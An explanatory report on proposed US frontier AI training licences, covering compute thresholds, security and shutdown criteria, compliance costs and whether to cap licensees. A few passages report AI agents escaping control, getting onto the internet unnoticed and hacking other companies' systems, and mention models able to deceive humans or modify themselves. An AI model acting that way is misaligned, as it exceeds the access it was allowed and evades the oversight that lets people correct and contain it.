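# Licences to train frontier AI models: who could get one, how they would be allocated, and whether newcomers could enter

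## What a licence to train frontier models is, and where the proposals stand

A frontier AI training licence would be government permission that a developer must hold before starting to train a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws usually identify such models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and a typical threshold is 10^26 FLOP. As of December 2026, the United States has no such licence, although several bills in Congress would create one or something close to it. The rules for granting, limiting and withdrawing licences would determine which firms may build frontier models, and whether firms, universities or public bodies that are not at the frontier today could join them.

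### What makes a rule a licence

Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits a particular person or firm to do it, as with driving a car or running a bank. Most activities need no such permission. The authority can refuse permission, attach conditions to it, or later revoke it, and an applicant cannot start until the authority decides.

That last feature distinguishes a licence from similar rules. Under a registration rule, a developer that has filed its papers can go ahead even if the agency never answers, because the law requires only filing. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Rep. Lori Trahan, contains a rule of this type. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.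 The bill does provide for licences, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that these go to independent verification organisations ("IVOs"), which check developers' work, and that developers themselves do not need one.

Disclosure duties are lighter still. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common elements. Developers under such laws must give information to the public or the state, but they decide for themselves whether to train. Certification is a third related approach, in which an expert body attests that a product or firm meets a standard. Certificates are usually optional, but if a statute requires one to do business, it works as a licence granted by a private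 body.

Case-by-case review of finished models is the hardest to distinguish from licensing, because the difference depends largely on whether the developer must wait for the government to act. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and if the evaluation ran past a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. An understaffed licensing office would instead keep developers waiting, and delays probably hurt newcomers more than established firms, which have products on sale in the meantime.

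Two other designs come closer to licensing. S. 2938, a Senate bill of 2025, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to comply with the programme rather than obtain permission. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Under a power to block, officials must find a reason to stop a model, whereas a licence puts the burden on the applicant.

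### Clusters, training and deployment

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), by a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, lists three stages at which a licence could apply: assembling a large computing cluster, training a model, and deploying it to users. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which developers train frontier models. OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model in one of those centres and another to sell access to it. A government could also issue a single licence covering all three stages, granted before work begins and kept only while the developer meets its conditions. Or it could license deployment alone and make approval depend on how the developer had trained the model.

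These choices affect a newcomer's finances as well as safety. A developer that needs only a deployment licence must pay for the whole training run before it learns whether it may sell the product, and it loses that money if the regulator objects to how it trained the model. With a training licence, it learns at least part of the answer before its largest expenses. Under cluster licences, a small developer that rents computers from a licensed cloud company might not need a licence of its own, but it would then depend on companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, some of which build competing models.

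The first argument for acting before training is that a trained model can be stolen. The model is a file of numbers (its "weights"), and whoever copies the file has the model. Smith gives the example of a developer that trains a frontier system on a poorly secured cluster, from which a competing country steals it. A deployment licence would come too late to prevent the theft, and it would not stop the thief from using the model. Security rules for the building, the chips and the staff therefore have to be in force during training.

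Some dangers also arise inside the company, before any customer uses the model. Smith made this point in general terms in 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 lawmakers could cite incidents. An announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It adds that in July it became known that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own, and that the company had taken nearly two weeks to notice. The release promotes a bill in heated language, but incidents of this kind are an argument against a scheme that begins only when a model is sold. Not all of them support a *training* licence, though. A company may use a model internally for months after training it, and a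 training licence would cover this period only if its conditions continued after the training run.

The main difficulty with licensing before training is that the regulator has no model to test. Smith concedes that the science of evaluating AI is at an early stage and that leading developers still discover capabilities in their models after release. If tests of finished models are unreliable, a regulator has reason to impose safeguards earlier, but an official reading an application cannot predict what a model will do when its developers can't. The regulator therefore has to judge the applicant's security, staff, plans and perhaps finances, and some organisations can meet conditions of that sort much more easily than others.

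### Open and capped schemes

An open scheme grants a licence to every applicant who meets the criteria, as with driving licences. A capped scheme fixes the number of licences, so the authority turns some qualified applicants away. Many cities have licensed taxis this way.

Open and capped schemes can both lead to permanent incumbents, meaning licensed developers whom nobody can displace, but in different ways. An open scheme sets no limit on the number of licences. An entrant may still fail because the criteria are expensive to meet or because the market favours whoever came first, and the government can lower the first of these barriers by rewriting its criteria. In a capped scheme, an entrant can meet every criterion and still have to wait until a licence lapses, its holder sells it, or the government issues another, so the rules on renewal and resale matter far more. An open scheme can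 also act as a cap in practice, for example if the regulator sets a security standard so high that only four companies in the country can meet it.

A pause is also a kind of cap, temporarily set at zero. When it ends, the companies that already own clusters and trained models will be best placed to apply first.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing entered mainstream American politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He recommended a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that governments needed to set safety standards, see what developers were doing and enforce compliance. It discussed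 licensing as one way to enforce compliance. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley issued a bipartisan framework that called for an independent oversight body to run a licensing regime for advanced models.

All three were outlines that neither fixed a number of licensees nor said how an authority should choose between rival applicants, and the word "licence" was often used loosely. Even Smith, writing a few months later, described a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body that then requires certain practices of them. Unless the body can also refuse developers, that is registration with duties attached.

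Little came of it at the time. New York legislators introduced an "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act" in the 2023–24 session, but it ended the session in committee, according to the New York State Senate's record of *Assembly Bill A8195*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing in 2023 with the federal government's later concern about overregulation and active opposition to state laws on frontier AI. In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced S. 2938, the testing bill, which would require less than their framework had.

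### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The proposal closest to a training licence is H.R. 10538, now in the House of Representatives. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced the proposal on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Accounts of the bill disagree on what a developer would need once the pause ended.

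*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, promises "clear rules and model review processes" but does not mention a permit. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department's rules would have to require firms to submit "pre-development plans" and later get final approval before public release. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the strictest requirement, a permitting process in which laboratories would need credentials from the department to work on advanced AI at all.

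The disagreement is over whether a developer must wait for the department to accept its pre-development plan before it starts training. If it must, the bill creates a training licence; if it can start as soon as it files the plan, the bill combines a notification duty with a deployment licence. Roll Call's phrase "final approval" is weak evidence of an earlier approval. Cappelletti and Roll Call both report that the bill requires permission before deployment, which is the safest reading. The evidence that it requires permission before training comes mainly from Wilkins's account.

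Wilkins reports that the secretary of the new department would have total authority to define "advanced" AI, the threshold above which a developer needs permission, and could move that threshold as the technology changed. This flexibility is useful because computing gets cheaper, and a fixed threshold would soon cover models that nobody fears. It also makes planning harder for an entrant, who might start raising money for a model below the threshold and then find that the model needs a licence because the threshold was lowered before the computers arrived.

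The bill would require approval for some models and ban more capable ones outright. The ban would cover superintelligence, which the summary defines to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. In 2024, Smith already described models that wrote software, solved mathematical problems and passed the bar exam. On a strict reading, the leading models of 2026 may therefore be banned, and the range of models that anyone could get approval for might be narrow. Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

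The summary and the press accounts do not specify who may apply, whether the number of permits would be limited, or whether today's developers would receive theirs automatically. The only condition Wilkins mentions is that laboratories give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. Penalties get far more attention. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

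### The law in December 2026

No US federal statute requires permission to train or release a frontier model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary review before release and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Mills (2026), *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The administration has still intervened in particular releases, and in August five Democratic senators complained that its oversight was unpredictable (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the European Commission and manage the models' risks, but they don't need a licence to train or release them.

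Congress has become much more active on AI since the elections of 3 November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills and finds that all of them include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models.

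Of the three bills, only MONITOR is a licensing bill in the sense used here. It would create a deployment licence, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use, which partly addresses the worry about harm before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities, or the inputs to its models, may grow. Such a limit would slow every developer without restricting how many there are, although a uniform limit would make it hard for a late starter to catch up. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues mention no cap on licensees in any of the three bills.

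None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The next Congress will be friendlier to these bills. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A mandatory licence would therefore need President Trump's consent or the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and, on that count, about 31 Republican representatives. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far, and the other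 two December bills have none.

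## What an applicant would have to show

A developer that crosses the trigger threshold needs a licence and must meet the entry criteria to get one. Lawmakers who want to protect newcomers can adjust either the threshold or the criteria. A higher threshold lets a small developer grow for longer before applying, but any developer that intends to compete at the frontier will eventually cross it and have to satisfy the same regulator as OpenAI or Google.

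### Who needs a licence

Most proposals set the threshold in training compute. Developers can calculate this from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, so they know before they start whether they need permission. S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with models of that size designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the advocacy group ControlAI, would require a training licence from 10^25 FLOP. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports the same figure for the Sanders–Casar bill. Once the bill's pause ended, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the new department. Requiring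 a charter to *build* these systems supports Wilkins's account, in which permission comes before training.

Whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP matters a good deal to newcomers. Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the lower threshold would cover a developer that was only trying to reproduce a three-year-old model.

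S. 5616 would impose duties during training but would not create a training licence. Developers would have to follow federal standards for protecting model weights and for red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws). Before release they would have to run a government-designed evaluation and notify a new office in the Commerce Department, which could complete a review within 90 days and prohibit the release. The bill also includes a non-binding "sense of Congress" that new requirements should not "bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery". Its binding sections contain no exemption or lower standard for small developers. The closest provision lets a federal standards body offer developers technical assistance.

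A compute threshold is easy to write into a statute, but compute is increasingly hard to measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes several difficulties. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether the compute for that data counts. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so some work is repeated. If models learn continuously after release, training never ends. A large developer can employ people to answer such questions in its favour and keep a model just under the threshold, while a small one will probably pay a law firm or stay well below it.

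Compute is also a less reliable guide to danger than it used to be. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024, which improved through reinforcement learning and by using more compute when answering. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the usual compute thresholds.

A threshold based on capabilities would target the danger directly, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft bill from a Washington advocacy group, therefore combines a compute threshold with a capability threshold. Under the draft, which the blogger thezvi reviews clause by clause in *RTFB*, developers would register any model trained with at least 10^24 FLOP and test it every month. If it scored 80% on any of several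 named benchmarks, they would have to stop training, because the model would then need a permit. A compulsory stop in the middle of a run could ruin a start-up that is renting thousands of chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer has little reason to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them brings it under regulation.

The remaining option is to define the threshold by the developer's size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does so in part. The bill is dated 23 July and sponsored by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text starts from models above 10^26 operations, then sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers that must register count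 as "large", and those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending count as "very large".

| Scheme | Trigger | What a developer above it would need |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | More than 10^26 operations | Security and red-teaming during development; evaluation and notice before release |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | A training licence |
| Sanders–Casar bill (Stan) | 10^25 operations or more | A charter, once the pause ends |
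| Center for AI Policy | 10^24 FLOP, then capability | Registration and monthly tests; permits if the model proves capable enough |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10^26 operations, over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending | Registration, a safety framework and a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10^26 operations, over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verifier |

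Under the FRONTIER Act's registration clause, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee, but the clause gives officials no power to reject a properly completed statement. Only verifiers need a licence. They must show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate, and the government must revoke their licences if, for example, their methods become obsolete.

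### Regulating the firm or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan go further than the FRONTIER Act and would define the covered firms without reference to their models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They do not argue for licensing, and they leave open what the covered firms should have to do.

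Their main argument is that many of the risks come from the organisation. A company can lose an algorithmic secret to a foreign government, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. A rule about the properties of models would cover none of these. American law regulates drugs one by one but banks largely as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A frontier developer that runs a constantly updated service for hundreds of millions of people looks more like the bank.

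Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that a high spending threshold is better for competition, because it leaves small companies alone and lets the regulator concentrate its limited expertise on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They are right, but the cost of building a given model falls over time, so a threshold of $1 billion a year will eventually miss someone who builds a dangerous model for $300 million. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, which favours entrants, perhaps too much. Because a developer counts as "large" only if it meets both financial tests, a start-up that has raised and spent $5 billion but sells nothing would owe only the basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours.

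Whether officials can lower the thresholds also affects entry. Under the FRONTIER Act, they may only raise them, and a change takes effect at least 180 days after publication. An investor can therefore be confident that a developer outside the rules today will stay outside if it does not grow. According to Wilkins, the Sanders–Casar bill would let its secretary raise or lower the threshold.

Regulating the firm has a drawback for newcomers that Ball and Ramakrishnan say little about. A regulator judging an organisation would naturally look at how it has behaved, and a new organisation has no track record. The approach that spares small firms at the threshold may therefore count against them when they apply.

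### Security of model weights

Weight security is probably the most expensive criterion to meet and the hardest to waive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who make a modest effort, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and SL5 those states' highest-priority operations. The RAND team expected SL5 to take years of work and help from national security agencies.

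It is hard to establish from outside which security level developers reach now, and the best public evidence is their own statements. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the measures were meant to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that singled the company out. That is somewhere between SL2 and SL3. If a regulator demanded SL4 at once, it might therefore find that nobody qualified. It might instead have to give today's developers several years to comply, and it would then need to decide whether newcomers got the same years. S. 5616 names no level and leaves the standard to the federal cybersecurity agency, working with the National Security Agency and others.

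An applicant could prove its security by letting an outside team try to steal the weights, and by opening its buildings, networks and access lists to inspectors. A firm without a track record can do all of this, because these checks test its current system. It may even find some of them easier, since a company of 80 people can limit access to the weights to five of them and has no ten-year-old internal software to repair. But it lacks money, because it must build the secure system before it has a model to sell.

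### Evaluations, safety cases and shutdown plans

An applicant with a finished model can submit test results. S. 5616 would have the government write the evaluation and compare each model with a baseline of how far a person could get towards a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack without the model. This suits newcomers well because everyone takes the same test and the result does not depend on who built the model.

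Before training, the regulator can only examine predictions. It might ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the planned system will be safe enough for a stated purpose, with evidence for each step. According to thezvi, the Center for AI Policy draft lists what such an argument should include: the maximum capabilities the developer intends, an explanation of why those are safe, a theory of how capabilities will develop during the run, a compute budget and a schedule. Developers should also explain what they will do if the model departs from the predictions, which may mean halting the run and telling the government.

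A newcomer can write such a plan and support it with experiments on small models. But the draft also gives credit for a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". An incumbent can compare its forecasts for its last four models with the results, while a firm training its first large model has no such record. A regulator could narrow this gap by having applicants forecast the results of a series of small runs, seal the forecasts and then do the runs under observation. The incumbent's evidence would still be better, because small runs predict large ones imperfectly.

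Shutdown plans are easier to prove. ControlAI would require applicants for a training licence to submit risk mitigation plans, including procedures for shutting down systems that pose unacceptable risks. A written procedure is weak evidence on its own, since an applicant can hire a consultant to write one. A drill is much better evidence, and new firms can pass one as well as established ones can. In a drill, an inspector orders a halt without warning and times how long the developer takes to stop the run, cut off outside access and account for every copy of the model.

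Legislators have started to ask for more on containment, which means keeping a model inside the computers where it is supposed to run. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such language after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Long experience at the frontier is not obviously an advantage on this criterion, because some experienced developers have had models escape.

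### Governance, insurance and ownership

Regulators judge governance mostly from documents and interviews. The FRONTIER Act suggests what these would cover, since its yearly audits would examine a developer's internal controls and check whether senior staff with real authority were responsible for the safety framework. A start-up could appoint such people on its first day, but it could not show that they had ever overruled the chief executive. Banking regulators judge new institutions partly by assessing the people who will run them, and an AI regulator could do the same. This would still let newcomers in, but probably only a rather narrow group, because engineers leaving OpenAI or Google would find it easier to get a licence than people from outside the industry.

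Financial responsibility means being able to pay for the harm one causes. The Center for AI Policy draft would let the regulator require liability insurance. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for AI catastrophes, so a newcomer might be unable to get insurance at any price. An applicant could post a bond instead, but it would have to be large. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk begins at $1 billion of property damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A $1 billion bond would equal a tenth of the annual budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, and twice the budget of a developer that spends $500 million.

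American nuclear operators handle a similar problem by pooling risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each buys private insurance and all contribute after a serious accident. A pool of AI developers would make cover available to entrants, but incumbents would be liable for a competitor's mistakes and would want some say over who joined.

Ownership is the easiest criterion to document. A private company that counted as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act would have to disclose everyone who held 5% or more of it, now or in the previous five years, which is a short list for a young company. Neither that bill nor S. 5616 restricts who may own a developer. A limit on foreign ownership would be much harder to meet, mainly for firms that had yet to raise their money. An incumbent with large domestic revenue can replace a foreign investor more easily than a start-up that depends on a foreign sovereign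 fund for most of its capital.

### Fixed rules and holistic judgement

The criteria can be a pass-or-fail checklist or factors that officials weigh in an overall judgement. The Center for AI Policy's draft takes the second approach. It sorts models into tiers by level of concern. Developers have no duties below 10^24 FLOP. Above that, the registration and monthly tests apply, and a model that has a dangerous capability or is near the frontier needs permits. The four kinds of permit cover the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment, and each permit applies to only one system or one collection of machines. Officials would score every application against published rubrics, which they would update at least once a year.

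There is also a fast track, with a form of under two pages, for systems such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and search engines. It would spare many specialised firms the full application, but it would not help an entrant that wants to build a general-purpose model.

The rubrics include an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Thezvi, who is sympathetic to much of the draft, objects to this criterion more than to almost anything else in it. The objection is that following the rules would not entitle anyone to a permit, and that officials could use their discretion to refuse applicants the administration disliked or to keep out newcomers generally.

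A scoring scheme could favour incumbents without any ill will. Suppose an applicant is scored out of ten on each of eight criteria, one of which is reputation, and needs 60 points to pass. An incumbent with full marks for reputation needs an average of 7.1 on the other seven criteria, while a newcomer with none needs 8.6. The newcomer would therefore need better security and better plans to pass, even though the same rules apply to both.

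Checklists also have a problem, as thezvi concedes, because a determined company will comply with the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A regulator that is not allowed to consider an applicant's bad faith therefore has to write much stricter rules for everyone. Stricter rules cost small firms most, so fixed rules do not necessarily make it easier for newcomers to enter.

A reasonable compromise would set fixed minimum standards where tests exist, as for weight security and shutdown drills, and leave the safety case to the regulator's judgement, because no test for it exists yet. The regulator could penalise an applicant for past violations without favouring older companies. Under S. 5616, the office would have to explain any prohibition and give technical feedback, which would help a newcomer fix the fault if it still had enough money. The developer could also request a second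 review with priority, and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide.

### What compliance would cost

No one has published a reliable figure for the cost of meeting a full set of such criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that it is $100 million a year for every developer. That would be 1% of the budget of an incumbent that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of an entrant that spends $500 million.

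After paying for compliance, the incumbent has $9.9 billion left and the entrant $400 million, so the incumbent's budget rises from 20 times the entrant's to about 25 times. On these numbers, compliance adds to the entrant's disadvantage, but the cost of training already separates the two firms. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed cost of compliance. If compliance costs $10 million, the entrant loses 2% of its budget, which hardly justifies a subsidy. If it costs $400 million, which is conceivable if the standard approaches SL5, the entrant has only $100 million left for training.

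The simplest remedy is a subsidy. To bring the entrant's burden down to 1% of its budget, the government would have to pay $95 million of the $100 million. Existing proposals offer much less relief. The Center for AI Policy draft would help small businesses with application fees and exempt research and open-source work from them, but fees would probably be a minor part of the cost. ControlAI would fund its regulator through fees on regulated companies. Such a scheme could also charge incumbents enough to pay for entrants' security, though that may be politically hard to arrange.

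Developers could reduce the cost by sharing secure facilities. If $60 million of the $100 million goes on a secure building, network and guards, and six developers share them, each pays $10 million and the entrant's total falls to $50 million, or 10% of its budget. But the facility would hold six sets of valuable weights, making it a more attractive target, and the tenants would have to trust one another's staff. Someone would also have to decide who got space, and if the facility filled up, entrants would have to wait for a place.

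Provisional licences would let a newcomer build a record by training under closer supervision before it met every criterion. A sensible version would have a compute ceiling, for instance 10^26 FLOP under a scheme whose licences start at 10^25. The ceiling is essential because a state that stole a frontier model from a company of 80 people would gain as much as if it had stolen the same model from Google.

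That point also limits the last remedy, which is to make requirements rise with scale. The FRONTIER Act does this, and Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance. If compliance in the example cost $20 million plus 0.8% of the budget, the incumbent would still pay $100 million, but the entrant would pay only $24 million, or 4.8% of its budget. Smaller firms can reasonably face lower fees and lighter audits and paperwork, but not weaker security requirements for a frontier model, because those depend on how dangerous the model is, and an entrant at the frontier is by definition building a dangerous one. Governments that want entrants should therefore help them pay for security rather than lower the standard.

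Tiers also make a developer's obligations jump when it crosses a threshold. A developer that first qualifies as large after the FRONTIER Act's initial year would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. A firm near the threshold might delay a product launch to keep its revenue under $50 million. Phasing in the obligations over a year or more would remove most of that incentive.

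### A start-up that rents its computers

Suppose that a start-up with 60 employees wants to train a frontier model on a cloud company's chips. It has no building, guards or hardware of its own, so it cannot prove by itself that the weights will be safe. The cloud company can prove that the premises, chips and network are secure, and the start-up has to do the same for the rest, mainly its staff, passwords and code. Federal procurement already divides responsibility this way. Under FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, a software firm that runs on an approved cloud can rely on the cloud's assessed controls and need only prove its own. A licensing scheme that copied this would remove much of the fixed cost for firms that rent. Without it, every tenant would have to document a data centre that it does not control and may not be allowed to inspect.

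Under ControlAI's proposal, cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would also need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers. That threshold is very low: about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach it, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP at that speed would take more than three years. S. 5616 requires only that owners report their data centres, and its threshold is a thousand times higher, at 10^20 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days at that speed. If small cloud companies decided that a compute licence was not worth the trouble, start-ups would have to rent from the largest providers, which are often their competitors. Customer checks are less of a worry, because S. 5616 would require them only for foreign customers and a genuine domestic start-up can identify itself.

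The Center for AI Policy draft would be harder on this firm. A hardware permit covers a particular collection of machines, so a start-up that wanted to add chips from a second provider in the middle of a run might have to wait for a new permit. It would also have to commit to the chips before knowing whether it would get a training permit. Thezvi worries about this situation, in which a developer gathers expensive resources, tries for the highest score it can and hopes that it is enough. An approval in principle, valid for perhaps a year and granted before the start-up signs its cloud contract, would solve most of the problem with little loss of safety.

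The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of companies under common control. If a large cloud company took control of the start-up, the 60-person firm could become a "very large" developer, with assessments at least every six months. A minority stake would not have this effect.

### A developer that publishes its weights

A developer that plans to publish its model's weights still needs to protect them from theft before release, because testing may show that the model is too dangerous to publish, and by then a thief could have it. Once the weights are public, there is nothing left to protect, and the FRONTIER Act reflects this by requiring cybersecurity only for "nonpublic" weights. The Act also treats publication as a change that may call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

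An open-weight developer could not meet several other criteria. It cannot shut down a model that other people are running on their own machines, so it could not provide the shutdown procedures that ControlAI would require. Nor could it enforce ControlAI's application licence, under which anyone building on a licensed model would declare its purpose. The Center for AI Policy's rubrics give credit for knowing who receives the weights, limiting access to permit holders, guarding against harmful fine-tuning and monitoring the system in use. An open-weight developer would score close to zero on all of these, even though the same draft exempts open-source projects from application fees. Thezvi regards open weights as unsafe whatever the developer does, so he would think it right to refuse a licence.

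S. 5616 is more accommodating because it counts publishing the weights as deployment, so the developer would take the same evaluation as everyone else and might pass. But its definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. Read literally, the definition would require a small company that downloaded a published frontier model and adapted it for, say, legal work to meet federal standards for protecting weights that are already public.

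A workable rule would separate permission to train a model from permission to publish it. The developer would get its training licence on the ordinary terms, including full security, and would later apply to publish. Approval would depend on tests in which evaluators removed the model's safeguards and fine-tuned it to do harm. A developer would not need a track record to take these tests, and an outside laboratory could run them. But the tests would be hard to pass at the frontier, and an entrant whose business plan depended on publishing might not learn whether it could publish until it had paid for the training run.

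## Whether to limit the number of licensees

No bill in Congress and no detailed licensing proposal published by early December 2026 appears to set a maximum number of licensees. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint modelled on aircraft certification, would have a regulator authorise each large training run, and it expects few models to need authorisation because they cost so much to train. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers four ways to slow development and assumes three frontier companies in its worked example. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and listed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but neither the plan nor the principles include a cap.

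Limiting the number of licensees has some academic support. The economist Wioletta Dziuda, who has modelled the race to build advanced AI, told UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news service, that governments could "seek to limit the number of competitors and then offer support". A cap might help because the government would have fewer sites to protect, fewer developers could cause an accident, those developers might race less, and each would have a valuable licence to lose.

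### Fewer sites to protect

Governments find it hard to hire the people needed to protect a frontier developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's warning that developers may need government help against state attackers. Amodei's plan would also place a resident team of outside evaluators in every frontier company. If a country had 200 people qualified for such work, five licensees would get 40 each and ten would get 20.

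Having fewer licensees also makes each site a more attractive target for theft. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, which considers a limit of one, concludes that China would probably find it harder to steal from a single project but might try harder.

The number of sites can also differ greatly from the number of firms, because a licensee may train in several data centres and several licensees may rent space in the same one. A government short of guards and inspectors could therefore limit frontier training to a few approved data centres and let any qualified developer use them. This would provide most of the security benefit of a cap without limiting the number of licensees.

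### The accident arithmetic

Suppose that each licensee has a probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these accidents are independent. The chance that all n licensees avoid a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, that chance is 9.6% with five licensees and 18.3% with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same reasoning to states, and calls a situation in which several powers each accept a double-digit risk "global Russian roulette".

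For small risks the total is close to n times p, so halving the risk at each licensee does about as much good as halving the number of licensees. Ten licensees at 1% each also give 9.6%. The benefit of a cap also depends heavily on the assumptions about p:

| Assumption | Five licensees | Ten licensees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents, 2% each | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| About half of each licensee's 2% comes from a cause common to all | 5.9% | 10.5% |
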